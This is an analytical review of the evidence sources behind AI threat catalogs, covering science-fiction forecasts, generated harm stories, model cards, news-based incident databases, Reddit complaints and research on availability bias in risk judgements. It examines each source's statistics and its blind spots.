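Yudkowsky's objection is strong against using fiction to decide how much weight a threat deserves, since ten films about robot uprisings are no better evidence for an uprising than one film. It is weaker against using fiction to widen a catalog's coverage, because a catalog-maker at first needs only a mechanism worth checking. HAL's conflicting instructions are worth checking because engineers really do give systems several goals at once, which would be true even if the film had never existed. But the objection still applies to which mechanisms get checked first, because if everyone starts with the films they know, they will investigate the same few possibilities very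 thoroughly.

### Science-fiction writers as forecasters

Science-fiction writers may still be good at foresight when they aren't writing a plot. Arb Research, a consultancy, tested this by scoring predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work to test people who were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. He chose these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction.

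The team collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the writers' non-fiction. It searched these for predictions about technology and had contractors mark each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The scorers also rated difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no existing trend to base it on. Karnofsky then looked at predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The table gives the share that came true, excluding ambiguous ones, with the counts of correct and incorrect predictions in brackets.

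| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 to 29) | 47% (129 to 148) | 32% (19 to 41) |
| Technology alone | 73% (11 to 4) | 51% (85 to 82) | 41% (14 to 20) |
| Difficult | 48% (10 to 11) | 58% (14 to 10) | 6% (1 to 16) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke imagined huge factories extracting metals from seawater with cheap fusion power, perhaps before the end of the twentieth century. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were rather safe, such as that nobody would have invented time travel.

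In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein not great but not terrible, and Karnofsky calls their record "fine". As Karnofsky admits, there is no obvious standard to compare it with, because a 44% hit rate could be excellent for bold predictions and poor for cautious ones. He also has a stake in the answer, because he has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and that claim depends on long-range forecasts having some value. Counting ambiguous predictions as wrong lowers the overall hit rates to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

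The scores have other weaknesses. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the team generally assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Nobody recorded how confident the writers were. Karnofsky sometimes disagreed with the scorers. The difficulty ratings also depend on what the scorers thought had seemed obvious several decades earlier.

Karnofsky doesn't draw out the result that is most useful for threat catalogs. His totals include predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Without the purely technological predictions, the hit rates are 32% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein. So all three were worse at predicting what people would do with a technology than what it would be able to do, and most AI harms depend on both. The numbers of predictions are small, but a Scientific American review of Asimov's 1964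 predictions is consistent with this. It attributes several of his misses to a lack of will or courage rather than to technical obstacles. For example, he expected a worldwide campaign for birth control, but opposition to contraception remained strong.

A hit rate also can't reveal what a writer left out. The same review notes that not even Asimov foresaw the internet, yet he lost no points for it in a method that scores only the predictions he made. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor inventions and missed the most important technology of the century would score 100%. The record of these writers is therefore some evidence that imaginative people can say true things about the distant future, but almost none about how complete a list of threats they would produce. (Nobody scored their fiction, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy of science-fiction plots at all.)

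### Stories written to find harms

People who write a story to find harms can choose an ordinary setting and do without a villain. The results don't have to sell tickets. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, generated such stories automatically from 38 ideas for health products:

1. **Set the scene.** A language model turned each idea into several situations, each with a user, a person affected, a setting, an expected benefit and a way things could go wrong.
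2. **Simulate it.** The model played the characters turn by turn, including their private thoughts, and updated the surroundings after each action.
3. **Shorten it.** The model rewrote the record of the simulation as a story of about five sentences.

In one of the stories, an AI system classifies a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps and has a raised resting heart rate. He explains that his job is physically hard but doesn't involve much walking. His doctor trusts the system and orders unnecessary tests, and the worker leaves feeling that nobody listened. The story shows clearly how a poor measurement and a doctor's misplaced trust could combine to harm a patient, but it wouldn't interest a film studio, and a newspaper would be unlikely to report it.

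The researchers then tested whether stories helped people think of harms. They recruited 45 people, mostly students or professionals in computing and related fields, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 15. Everyone attended a short tutorial and listed at least two good and two bad uses in a model card, a document that describes an AI system's uses and limits. One group did this without stories. Another first read one story about a benefit and one about a harm. The third read the same kinds of stories and discussed them with AI characters who played a moderator and experts such as a nurse or an engineer.

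| | No stories | Read stories | Read and discussed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms given | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Damage to health or well-being | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Loss of services or benefits | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| Privacy violations | 23% | 14% | 12% |
| Those three types together | 79% | 61% | 43% |

Zhao and colleagues' abstract is slightly misleading about this result. It says that people without stories focused on "privacy and well-being (79.1%)", but that figure also includes the loss of services or benefits, without which the share was 55%. The abstract also says that people who read stories covered all 17 types of harm, but only the discussion group did. Reading alone raised the number of types from seven to ten.

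The larger gain may therefore have come from the discussion, and it is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the participants' own imagination. The AI characters asked about ethical problems, and the software offered hints and "what if" questions about bias, misuse and unsuitable settings. The instructions for generating the stories had also called for examples of stereotyped predictions and neglect of cultural differences, so a participant who mentioned stereotyping after reading one may have taken the idea from the story. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that people, rather than the language model, decided what counted as a harm. Participants did make that decision when they wrote down harms, but the model had a large influence on what they were thinking about.

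The count of 17 is also fragile. Seven types appeared only in the discussion group, and three of those rest on a single answer each. The two people who sorted the answers into types agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance), so a few different decisions could have removed several types. Zhao and colleagues report very strong statistical significance, but calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same answers, which can make a result from 45 people look far more certain than it is. A follow-up with 150 simulated participants gave a similar pattern, but this is weak support because language models produced those answers too.

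Even so, many of the additional harms are mundane. Five answers in the discussion group concerned economic loss, which nobody in the other groups mentioned. Six answers in that group concerned alienation, the distress of dealing with a system that doesn't suit one's needs, compared with three in the group that only read the stories and one in the group without stories. Someone in the discussion group also thought of the extra work patients do to correct an AI system's mistakes. This is reasonable evidence that stories, at least with a guided discussion, can bring out everyday harms. However, environmental damage, which is on Zhao and colleagues' own list of healthcare harms, doesn't appear in the results for any group.

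Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a broader set of answers isn't necessarily more accurate. They measured how many types of harm people named and how evenly the answers were spread across them, but not whether the harms were likely or serious. All three groups gave a similar number of answers, so new types partly replaced common ones, and mentions of privacy fell from 14 to 8. If privacy violations are among the most serious risks of these products, the discussion improved coverage but made the number of mentions a worse guide to seriousness. Estimating likelihood requires other evidence, and one suggestion is to pair scenarios with insurers' loss estimates.

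### Which scenarios researchers write

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Finding threats was the main purpose of only ten. The largest group, 22 papers, used scenarios to learn what people needed or valued.

The ten threat papers followed the "hot topic" technologies of their time. One in 2019 was about smart-home devices, one in 2020 about privacy, three in 2022 and 2023 about virtual or augmented reality, and four in 2024 about AI. The whole collection shows the same shift. All five papers on privacy technologies came out in 2020 or earlier, all five on virtual or augmented reality came out in 2022 or later, and 20 of the 21 on AI date from 2022 onwards.

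With numbers this small, a couple more papers could change the pattern. It also makes sense to study a new technology before its harms are widespread, when scenarios are more useful than an incident database. But the 2019 paper examined the privacy and safety risks of connected devices for children, and those devices still posed risks after researchers moved on to headsets. A catalog-maker who collected only recent scenarios would find plenty about AI and very little about the older technologies that AI systems now run on.

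Who writes the scenarios also matters. In 21 of the 59 papers, participants did little more than rate or comment on scenarios, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written them. Barnett and colleagues quote researchers who complain that popular scenarios centre on the needs of affluent white people in wealthy countries. In twelve papers, researchers tried to correct this by working with groups that technology companies often overlook. In one, researchers and members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through the community together and discussed which technologies might help.

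Scenarios can also make a listed harm easier to act on. In one of the 2024 papers, a participant who had tried many tools for AI ethics said that clients "hate how abstract they are", and preferred working through a specific case. An entry such as "over-reliance on automated advice" may mean little to a hospital manager until someone describes a doctor who relied on that advice and didn't order a test the patient needed.

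## What the sources contain when sorted into the same categories

It is hard to tell whether news reports contain more fraud than expert lists do when each source uses its own categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorted three sources into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. The AI Incident Database supplied all 869 incidents it held in January 2025. The MIT repository, which then drew on 43 frameworks, supplied risks described by researchers. The third source was model cards, in which developers describe their own models' limits.

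### What developers write in model cards

The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Rao and colleagues collected them in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, but most developers had written nothing there.

| Stage | Model cards |
|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 |
| With a section on risks or limits | 64,116 |
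| With real information in that section | 9,668 |
| After removing copies | 2,672 |

In 52,983 cards, the risk section still contained the template's placeholder text requesting information. Only about 2% of all cards contained substantive information about risk, and most of those repeated another card's text. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often keep its original risk section.

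GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then extracted each risk as a short phrase. It agreed with human annotators 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The 9,668 cards yielded 37,401 mentions, about four each. The researchers removed repeats with software and then by hand, leaving a catalog of 2,863 distinct risks. Some are too vague to use, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes". Others are as specific as a bias "toward anime female characters".

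The same model sorted the risks into domains. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a domain only if it came up at least twice. On 50 hand-labelled risks, it agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. On the MIT repository, it matched the existing human labels 83% of the time, and some of the mismatches were entries that fit two domains equally well. Rao and colleagues also used the model to classify incidents but report no accuracy test for them. This is a gap because an incident description is a narrative and may be harder to classify than a one-line risk.

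| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, combined with system safety | 27% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
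| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included in the 40% above | 24% |

(The 40% is what the researchers' other five domains leave over.)

Developers mostly write about faults they can see while building and testing a model. Lack of capability or robustness makes up 35% of their mentions. A typical example is a model that can't handle long texts. Discrimination and system failures together account for 81% of developers' mentions. These concerns are warranted, since the same two categories account for 51% of the incidents, including one in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers.

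Developers' attention to malicious use seems to have grown. Malicious use made up about 1% of the distinct risks in 2022 and 4% in 2024. But the 2022 collection had only 474 distinct mentions, so the 1% represents roughly five of them.

The developers' column also has an oddity. Rao and colleagues say they counted all 37,401 mentions for this comparison, including copies, because the other two sources also contain repeats. Yet they report the same shares, 44% and 37%, for the catalog with copies removed. Copying may have hardly affected the shares, but that would be surprising, because a popular model's warnings can appear on hundreds of cards.

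### What the gaps can show

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, since these make up a larger share of incidents than of either group's concerns. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of researchers' risks but 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues call researchers' attention to these harms "forward-looking", because they take longer to appear and reach the news less often.

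Each interpretation is reasonable by itself, but the two are hard to reconcile. The shares of incidents add up to 100%, so if the database misses slow harms, the share of everything else, including malicious use, will be too high.

Undercounting of slow harms could by itself explain the researchers' apparent blind spot for malicious use. About 35 of the 869 incidents are socioeconomic or environmental, and about 191 are malicious. As a rough calculation, suppose the database caught only a tenth of the socioeconomic and environmental incidents it would have caught if they were as visible as fraud. Correcting for this would raise the 35 to 350 and the total to 1,184. Malicious use would then make up 16% of incidents, slightly less than its share of researchers' risks.

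The factor of ten is invented, but a smaller one could explain the 22-to-4 ratio between the two domains. If a malicious incident were a third more likely than a socioeconomic harm to pass each of the six reporting filters, it would be (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6, times as likely to be recorded in a database. Equal numbers of both harms would then produce roughly the ratio in the table.

The columns also count different things. An incident is an event, whereas an entry in the repository is usually a *kind* of event. If a framework lists fraud as one of 20 risks, fraud makes up 5% of its entries however common it is, so the small share doesn't mean the framework's writers overlooked it.

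The gap between researchers and incidents may be wider for fraud than the table suggests. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns for 7%. Cyberattacks and weapons, which belong to the same domain, account for almost none. Researchers write about cyberattacks and weapons a great deal, so fraud must make up less than the domain's 17% share of their entries, and perhaps much less.

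Developers have more reason to leave out malicious use than the 4% suggests. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and the developer of a program that sorts customer reviews has little reason to warn about deepfakes. The cards for models that could obviously be misused are more worrying. One video generator's card warned only that the model "outputs realistic faces", which, as Rao and colleagues point out, could refer to many harms and doesn't help anyone prevent them.

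Some conclusions hold regardless of which incidents journalists report. Model cards almost never mention over-reliance, effects on jobs or environmental harm, but researchers' lists often do. Uneven news coverage can't explain that difference, because both sources list possible harms, not reported incidents. The incidents also show that deepfake fraud happens, so a catalog for image or video models is incomplete if it omits this threat.

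### A second news-based dataset

If the incident shares reflected the true pattern of AI harms, another dataset built from news should have similar shares. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger dataset that groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents and also uses the MIT taxonomy. The table compares RiskNet's six most common subdomains with the closest figures from Rao and colleagues.

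| Kind of threat | AI Incident Database | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | Most of the 24% for system safety | 20% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Close to 0 | 18% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | 12% |
| False or misleading information | Up to 13% | 11% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 1% | 9% |
| Loss of privacy | 7% | 6% |

The sources agree fairly well in four of the six rows. The two large differences are in cybersecurity, which hardly appears in the AI Incident Database but is one of the main threats in RiskNet. A catalog built from only one of these datasets would give hacking either almost no weight or a great deal.

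Differences in collection probably explain part of this. About two-thirds of RiskNet's reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, covering October 2023 to December 2025. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the seller decided what was negative. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC supply only about 2% of the reports. RiskNet also covers all of 2025, whereas Rao and colleagues' incidents end in January 2025, so any growth in AI-assisted hacking after that would appear only in RiskNet.

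The rules for counting differ too. Rao and colleagues' classifier assigned each incident to a single domain, but RiskNet's could assign several. If a thief used a flaw in an AI tool to steal customer records, the theft might be counted in three rows of RiskNet's table, as a cyberattack, a security vulnerability and a loss of privacy.

RiskNet's classifier is also unreliable at this level of detail. On incidents that experts had labelled, it scored an average of 0.37 out of 1 across the subdomains, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The average was 0.58 when common subdomains were given more weight. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 93%, but that figure counts every label the classifier correctly left off as a success. With 25 subdomains and, say, two correct labels per incident, a program that never assigned a label would be 92% accurate.

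For the seven broad domains, the figure corresponding to 0.37 was 0.61. Rao and colleagues' classifier scored 0.81 on short statements of risk from the MIT repository, each with one label. Real incidents are probably harder to classify, so the paper's incident column may contain more errors than the 83% accuracy suggests.

Nobody can yet say how much of the difference in cybersecurity comes from collection and how much from classification. Random errors alone would be unlikely to leave four rows in fair agreement and concentrate the disagreement in two related ones, but a systematic tendency to label any security story as a cyberattack could. Zhang and colleagues could test this by publishing separate shares for the AI Incident Database reports that RiskNet includes. If hacking still came to 18% of those reports, the classifier or the counting rules would be responsible for the difference.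 If it fell to almost nothing, the difference would come from the additional news.

Slow harms appear rare in both datasets. No socioeconomic subdomain reached RiskNet's top six, so each accounts for at most about 6% of its incidents. RiskNet's collection rules make this likely, because a report must identify an actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place to be included as an incident. In a sample of 2,000 articles about AI, 193 described a specific harmful event, while 407 discussed risks without one. RiskNet keeps such discussions separately and doesn't turn them into incidents. The agreement between the datasets is therefore weak evidence that slow harms are rare, because both would leave most of them out even if they were common.

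RiskNet can also count a heavily covered event more than once. The software adds a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. This strictness was necessary because a looser rule had grouped more than 260,000 reports into one "incident". But in a test with 351 known incidents, the stricter rule produced 476. An event with 50 differently worded articles has many more chances to be split into separate incidents than an event with two.

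### Checking incidents by hand

Human coders can avoid some of a classifier's mistakes, but they apply their own rules. Two members of Li and colleagues' team read and coded all 499 of their generative-AI incidents, discussing every disagreement. They found malicious use in 198 (40%), nearly twice the 22% that Rao and colleagues found across all kinds of AI, even though many of the incidents came from the same database.

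The two figures can both be right. Generative AI makes it easy to fake a voice or a face, unlike other AI systems such as warehouse robots. Li and colleagues also recorded malicious use as a *cause*, so a fake nude image counts as malicious use whatever damage it does, whereas the MIT domains sort mostly by type of risk. False statements by the AI were a common failure in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure in those that produce images, audio or video. This supports the explanation that developers on Hugging Face rarely mention misuse partly because most of their models work with text.

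Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who hadn't used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the victims were using the system. Model cards are written for people who will use the model, so they are unlikely to include warnings about harm to anyone else.

Coding incidents by hand doesn't remove the bias in which incidents make the news, and it can add a further bias towards severe harms. The team recorded at most two harms per incident and chose the most severe if there were more. When a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. These rules are sensible for incomplete reports, but they make small, everyday harms less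 visible. The energy and labour that AI systems consume contributed to only three of the 499 incidents.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC, also by hand, and found that fake content, including impersonation and non-consensual images, was again the most common type. Developers disclosed few of the incidents themselves. The study may have missed many relevant cases because it relied on AIAAIC's labels. From 622 reports, the researchers selected the 210 labelled as privacy or ethics issues. When they checked 20 of the others, 12 also fitted their definitions. If the same were true of all the unlabelled reports, the selection would have missed about 250 relevant cases, more than it included. The researchers say that the 12 showed similar patterns to the rest, so the selection may still reflect the types of harm, even though it probably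 undercounts them.

### What users complain about

None of these sources is based on asking people who use AI every day what went wrong. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for these users' descriptions of problems on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, so other researchers could afford to repeat it.

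Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, derived their categories from the posts, whereas the MIT team started from an existing taxonomy. The language model listed the problems in each post, merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. A post could belong to several categories. The model's training data presumably included earlier taxonomies, so the categories may not be fully independent of them.

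| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% |
| Invented facts and other errors | 16% |
| Psychological distress | 14% |
| Technical glitches and outages | 14% |
| Account bans, moderation and lack of human support | 14% |
| Privacy | 13% |
| Bias and unfairness | 12% |
| Financial harm | 11% |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 9% |
| Misleading content | 8% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% |
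| Copyright and creative work | 2% |

The posts differ sharply from the news. Only 3% mention fraud, scams or impersonation, and 0.4% mention political disinformation. Complaints about how algorithms manage gig workers, such as delivery drivers, make up 6%. One driver accepted an order at 2.45pm, was told to collect it by 2.43pm, and then lost points for being late. A newspaper is unlikely to report a single case like this, but a company that makes the same mistake thousands of times a day could do a lot of damage.

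Two researchers compared the new taxonomy with the 24 MIT subdomains. They judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and didn't cover three: concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Partial coverage often meant that Reddit users described the everyday side of a threat. For example, the taxonomy includes cyberattacks but not weapons, and agents that ignore instructions but not AI that pursues its own goals more generally. Some of the matches are generous, such as counting competition between developers as partly covered because users complain about exaggerated marketing.

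Rowe and colleagues found posts about the threats their taxonomy lacks, but too few to form a category. They suggest that people find it difficult to connect something like environmental damage to a particular AI product. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and few people experience the concentration of power as a specific event that happened to them.

The taxonomy also contains harms that have no place of their own in the MIT one:

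- **Grief over lost AI companions.** About 8,500 posts described distress when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.
- **The burden of premature adoption at work.** Employees described managers who ordered them to use AI without understanding it, and colleagues who left them to check pages of poor output.
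- **Different kinds of privacy harm.** The MIT taxonomy has one subdomain for privacy. The Reddit taxonomy separates leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, surveillance, and the use of people's data for training without their consent.

One post about business secrets described a junior developer pasting more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database. The customers probably never found out, and the employer had no reason to tell a journalist. Users' accounts can get past the disclosure filter because a colleague can describe the event anonymously. But they are still subject to the filters for detection and attribution. Applicants can't complain about an algorithm if they don't know it rejected them. When a rejection comes within minutes, some applicants assume that software made the decision. They may well be right, but readers can't confirm it from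 the post.

### How reliable the Reddit figures are

The filter that selected the posts had a precision of 0.70, so about 30% of the 575,000, or some 170,000, probably don't describe an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues made the filter inclusive to avoid missing unusual complaints, and they report that it found 97% of the relevant posts.

That 97% is too optimistic. They measured it on a sample of 100 posts, half of which the filter had accepted and half rejected. In the full collection it rejected nine times as many as it accepted. The reported scores imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was really about harm. If the same 2% of all the rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 and found roughly 80% of the total. (One post in 50 is a shaky basis for any estimate, including this one.)

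The category shares also depend on what counts as harm. About 38% of the user-frustration posts concern minor annoyances, and Rowe and colleagues consider many of the complaints in this category a low priority for policymakers. Another 7% of all posts express anxiety about AI. The distress is real, but people can become anxious after reading the news, so Reddit isn't a fully independent check on news coverage.

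Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the study probably underrepresents harms to older people, women and people who don't speak English. The researchers narrowed the population further by choosing the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportion of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026. More than half of the posts about lost companions came from three subreddits, all devoted to chatbots. Choosing subreddits by their posts at the end of the period also tends to exaggerate growth, because subreddits where people had stopped discussing AI by then were less likely to qualify.

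Rowe and colleagues argue that this method could detect new harms within days, well before a newspaper or an expert taxonomy would. The spikes in grief line up closely with OpenAI's announcements, but the researchers found them afterwards, when they already had all 18 months of posts. No one has yet tested whether the system can pick out an unfamiliar harm in new posts before other people notice it.

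### The source types side by side

The table below combines these comparisons with the evidence on red-teaming, company reports and fiction. "Overweights" means that a source gives a category more weight than the other sources do, because nobody has a complete count of AI harms to compare against. The last column rates the evidence for each source's tendencies, not the quality of the source.

| Source | Tends to overweight | Tends to miss | Strength of the evidence |
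|---|---|---|---|
| News and incident databases | Sudden events with an obvious link to AI, such as deepfakes | Slow or diffuse harms, and harms in places that editors don't search | Strong that slow harms are missing, because the rules exclude many of them; weak on how many |
| Expert literature | Risks that writers repeat or divide into many entries | Harms known mainly within one industry or outside English-language research | Strong on repetition and splitting; weak on what is missing |
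| Expert panels | Possibly the members' own specialities and easily imagined disasters | Threats absent from the list they rate | Weak to moderate; mostly the researchers' own well-reasoned suspicions |
| Model cards | Technical faults and bias | Fraud, over-reliance, and effects on work and the environment | Strong that developers rarely mention these; weak on how often they should |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks and categories chosen in advance | Harms that take months or depend on how an institution uses the system | Moderate; interviews and reviews agree, but few interviewees worked in industry |
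| Company misuse reports | New and notable cases | Routine misuse, misuse the company didn't detect, and gradual harm to its own users | Strong on the choice of cases, which Anthropic states openly; weak on the undetected misuse |
| Users' accounts | Everyday problems with popular products | Harms victims can't see, and threats to society as a whole | Moderate; one very large study of one unrepresentative website |
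| Fiction and invented scenarios | Machines that make dramatic decisions, and whichever technology is fashionable | In commercial fiction, harms without a clear decision or culprit | Weak; it relies on a language model's memory of plots and on small studies |

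## Why people overweight vivid cases and overlook gaps in a list

Even with perfect sources, someone compiling a threat catalog would have to judge how common each threat is and whether the list is complete. Psychologists have studied both judgements since the 1970s, mostly using diseases, accidents and cars that won't start. Some of their best-known findings have held up better than others.

Much of this research builds on Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973), which proposes that people judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the **availability heuristic**. For example, most people think more English words start with K than have K as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In ordinary text, K is more often the third letter. The heuristic usually works, since common things tend to be easy to remember,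 but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

Availability can also make people underestimate disasters. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites research finding that flood plain residents tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after a quake, then fall steadily as memories fade. Similarly, someone might underrate an AI catastrophe because nothing like it has happened, or overrate it after watching a film about one.

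Discussing a remote danger may make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues give the example of genetic engineers in the 1970s who warned the public that new organisms might escape from laboratories. The debate became heated, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. This is only an anecdote, and some of the alarm may have been a reasonable response to a warning from experts. But the example is relevant to people who publish lists of hypothetical threats.

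### Guessing how many people die

The classic test of availability outside the laboratory used causes of death, for which official statistics provide the right answers. In one experiment from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), students learned how many Americans died each year from one cause, then estimated the number for 40 others. The table shows some estimates from the 39 students who were told that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few enormous guesses.

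| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The estimates contain two separate errors. First, they vary far too little. Students generally guessed too high for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and too low for more common ones. This could happen even if how dramatic a death was had no effect on their guesses, but because many dramatic causes are rare, it is easy to mistake for an effect of drama.

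The second error appears among causes that are about equally common. Students gave relatively high estimates for tornadoes, floods and homicide, and relatively low ones for asthma, diabetes and stroke. They put homicide at less than half its true number, but that was still about twice what their other answers would predict for a cause that common. The usual summary, that people "overestimate" homicide, is true of these students only in that relative sense.

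In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to choose the more common of two causes of death in 106 pairs. The students got 71% of the pairs right and the League members 77%. Both groups usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined. Such judgments are accurate enough to separate very common threats from very rare ones, but not to rank threats of similar frequency.

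Warning people about these errors didn't help. In one test, students saw 19 pairs that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier average answers, and tried to improve on them. Some also read an explanation of how publicity and memorable deaths can distort judgement. On average, the students who read it got closer to the truth than the earlier answers 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. A note at the top of a catalog asking readers not to be swayed by dramatic cases would probably have as little effect.

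### What newspapers report

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news was partly to blame, so they counted the deaths reported in the students' local newspaper on 184 days in 1975. Nineteen of the 41 causes never appeared, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space.

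Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then checked whether the result came from one unusual newspaper. They examined two papers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year. Slovic and colleagues report that diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but homicide got about three times as many articles. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long.

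The pattern has lasted. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* describes a comparison of monthly deaths from 14 risks with articles by several major American publishers from 1999 to 2020. Heart disease was mentioned once for every 323 deaths, and homicide roughly once for every three. Our World in Data, a research publisher, made a similar comparison for 2023, which FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) summarises. In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News, homicide and drug overdoses had a larger share of coverage than of deaths, while cancer and heart disease had a smaller one.

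Newspaper editors can have good reasons to report a murder rather than a heart attack, such as helping to catch the murderer. As a result, news coverage doesn't show how often people die of each cause. It's a mistake to treat a collection of articles as a representative sample of what happens, and AI incident databases make that mistake very easy.

### Does coverage distort people's estimates?

In the two-newspaper study, the number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other when the researchers statistically removed the effect of actual frequency, which could have raised both coverage and estimates. People's estimates seemed to depart from the actual frequencies in much the same way as the newspapers'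 coverage did.

This still doesn't prove that newspapers caused people's errors. Editors may choose stories about dangers that already worry their readers, and Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that influence could run in both directions. A third factor could also affect both coverage and people's estimates. A murder is frightening and makes a good story, so an editor may print it, and a reader may remember a similar case from a film or a neighbour without learning anything from the newspaper. Showing that coverage caused the errors would require something like an experiment in which researchers randomly varied what people read and then asked for their estimates.

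If distorted coverage reliably distorted estimates, the two should also occur together in other countries and decades. To test this, Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, combined the 1978 data with studies from Germany (2005) and Switzerland (2012) that had used the same causes of death. Pachur classified 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as nondramatic, and also asked 250 people to rate how dramatic each one was.

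In all three datasets, the media covered dramatic causes more than their frequency warranted. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 data. Across all three datasets, the results were about seven times as likely if drama had no effect on people's errors as if it had one. Estimates did correlate with the number of cases of each cause that people knew of among their friends, relatives and acquaintances.

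The comparison also slightly favored the original result, because Pachur based the two categories partly on what the 1978 researchers had written about the causes people overestimated. The independent ratings are a check on this, and they also showed a bias in the 1978 data but not in the later studies.

The paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is too strong, though. Pachur found eight more datasets with estimates but no measure of media coverage. Across all eleven datasets, the ratings showed a small tendency to overestimate dramatic causes, and the evidence on whether drama mattered became inconclusive. Pachur also compared the order of causes, a method that can't detect errors that leave the order unchanged. The safest conclusion is that news coverage clearly favours dramatic deaths, while any similar bias in people's estimates is weaker and less reliable than textbooks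 suggest.

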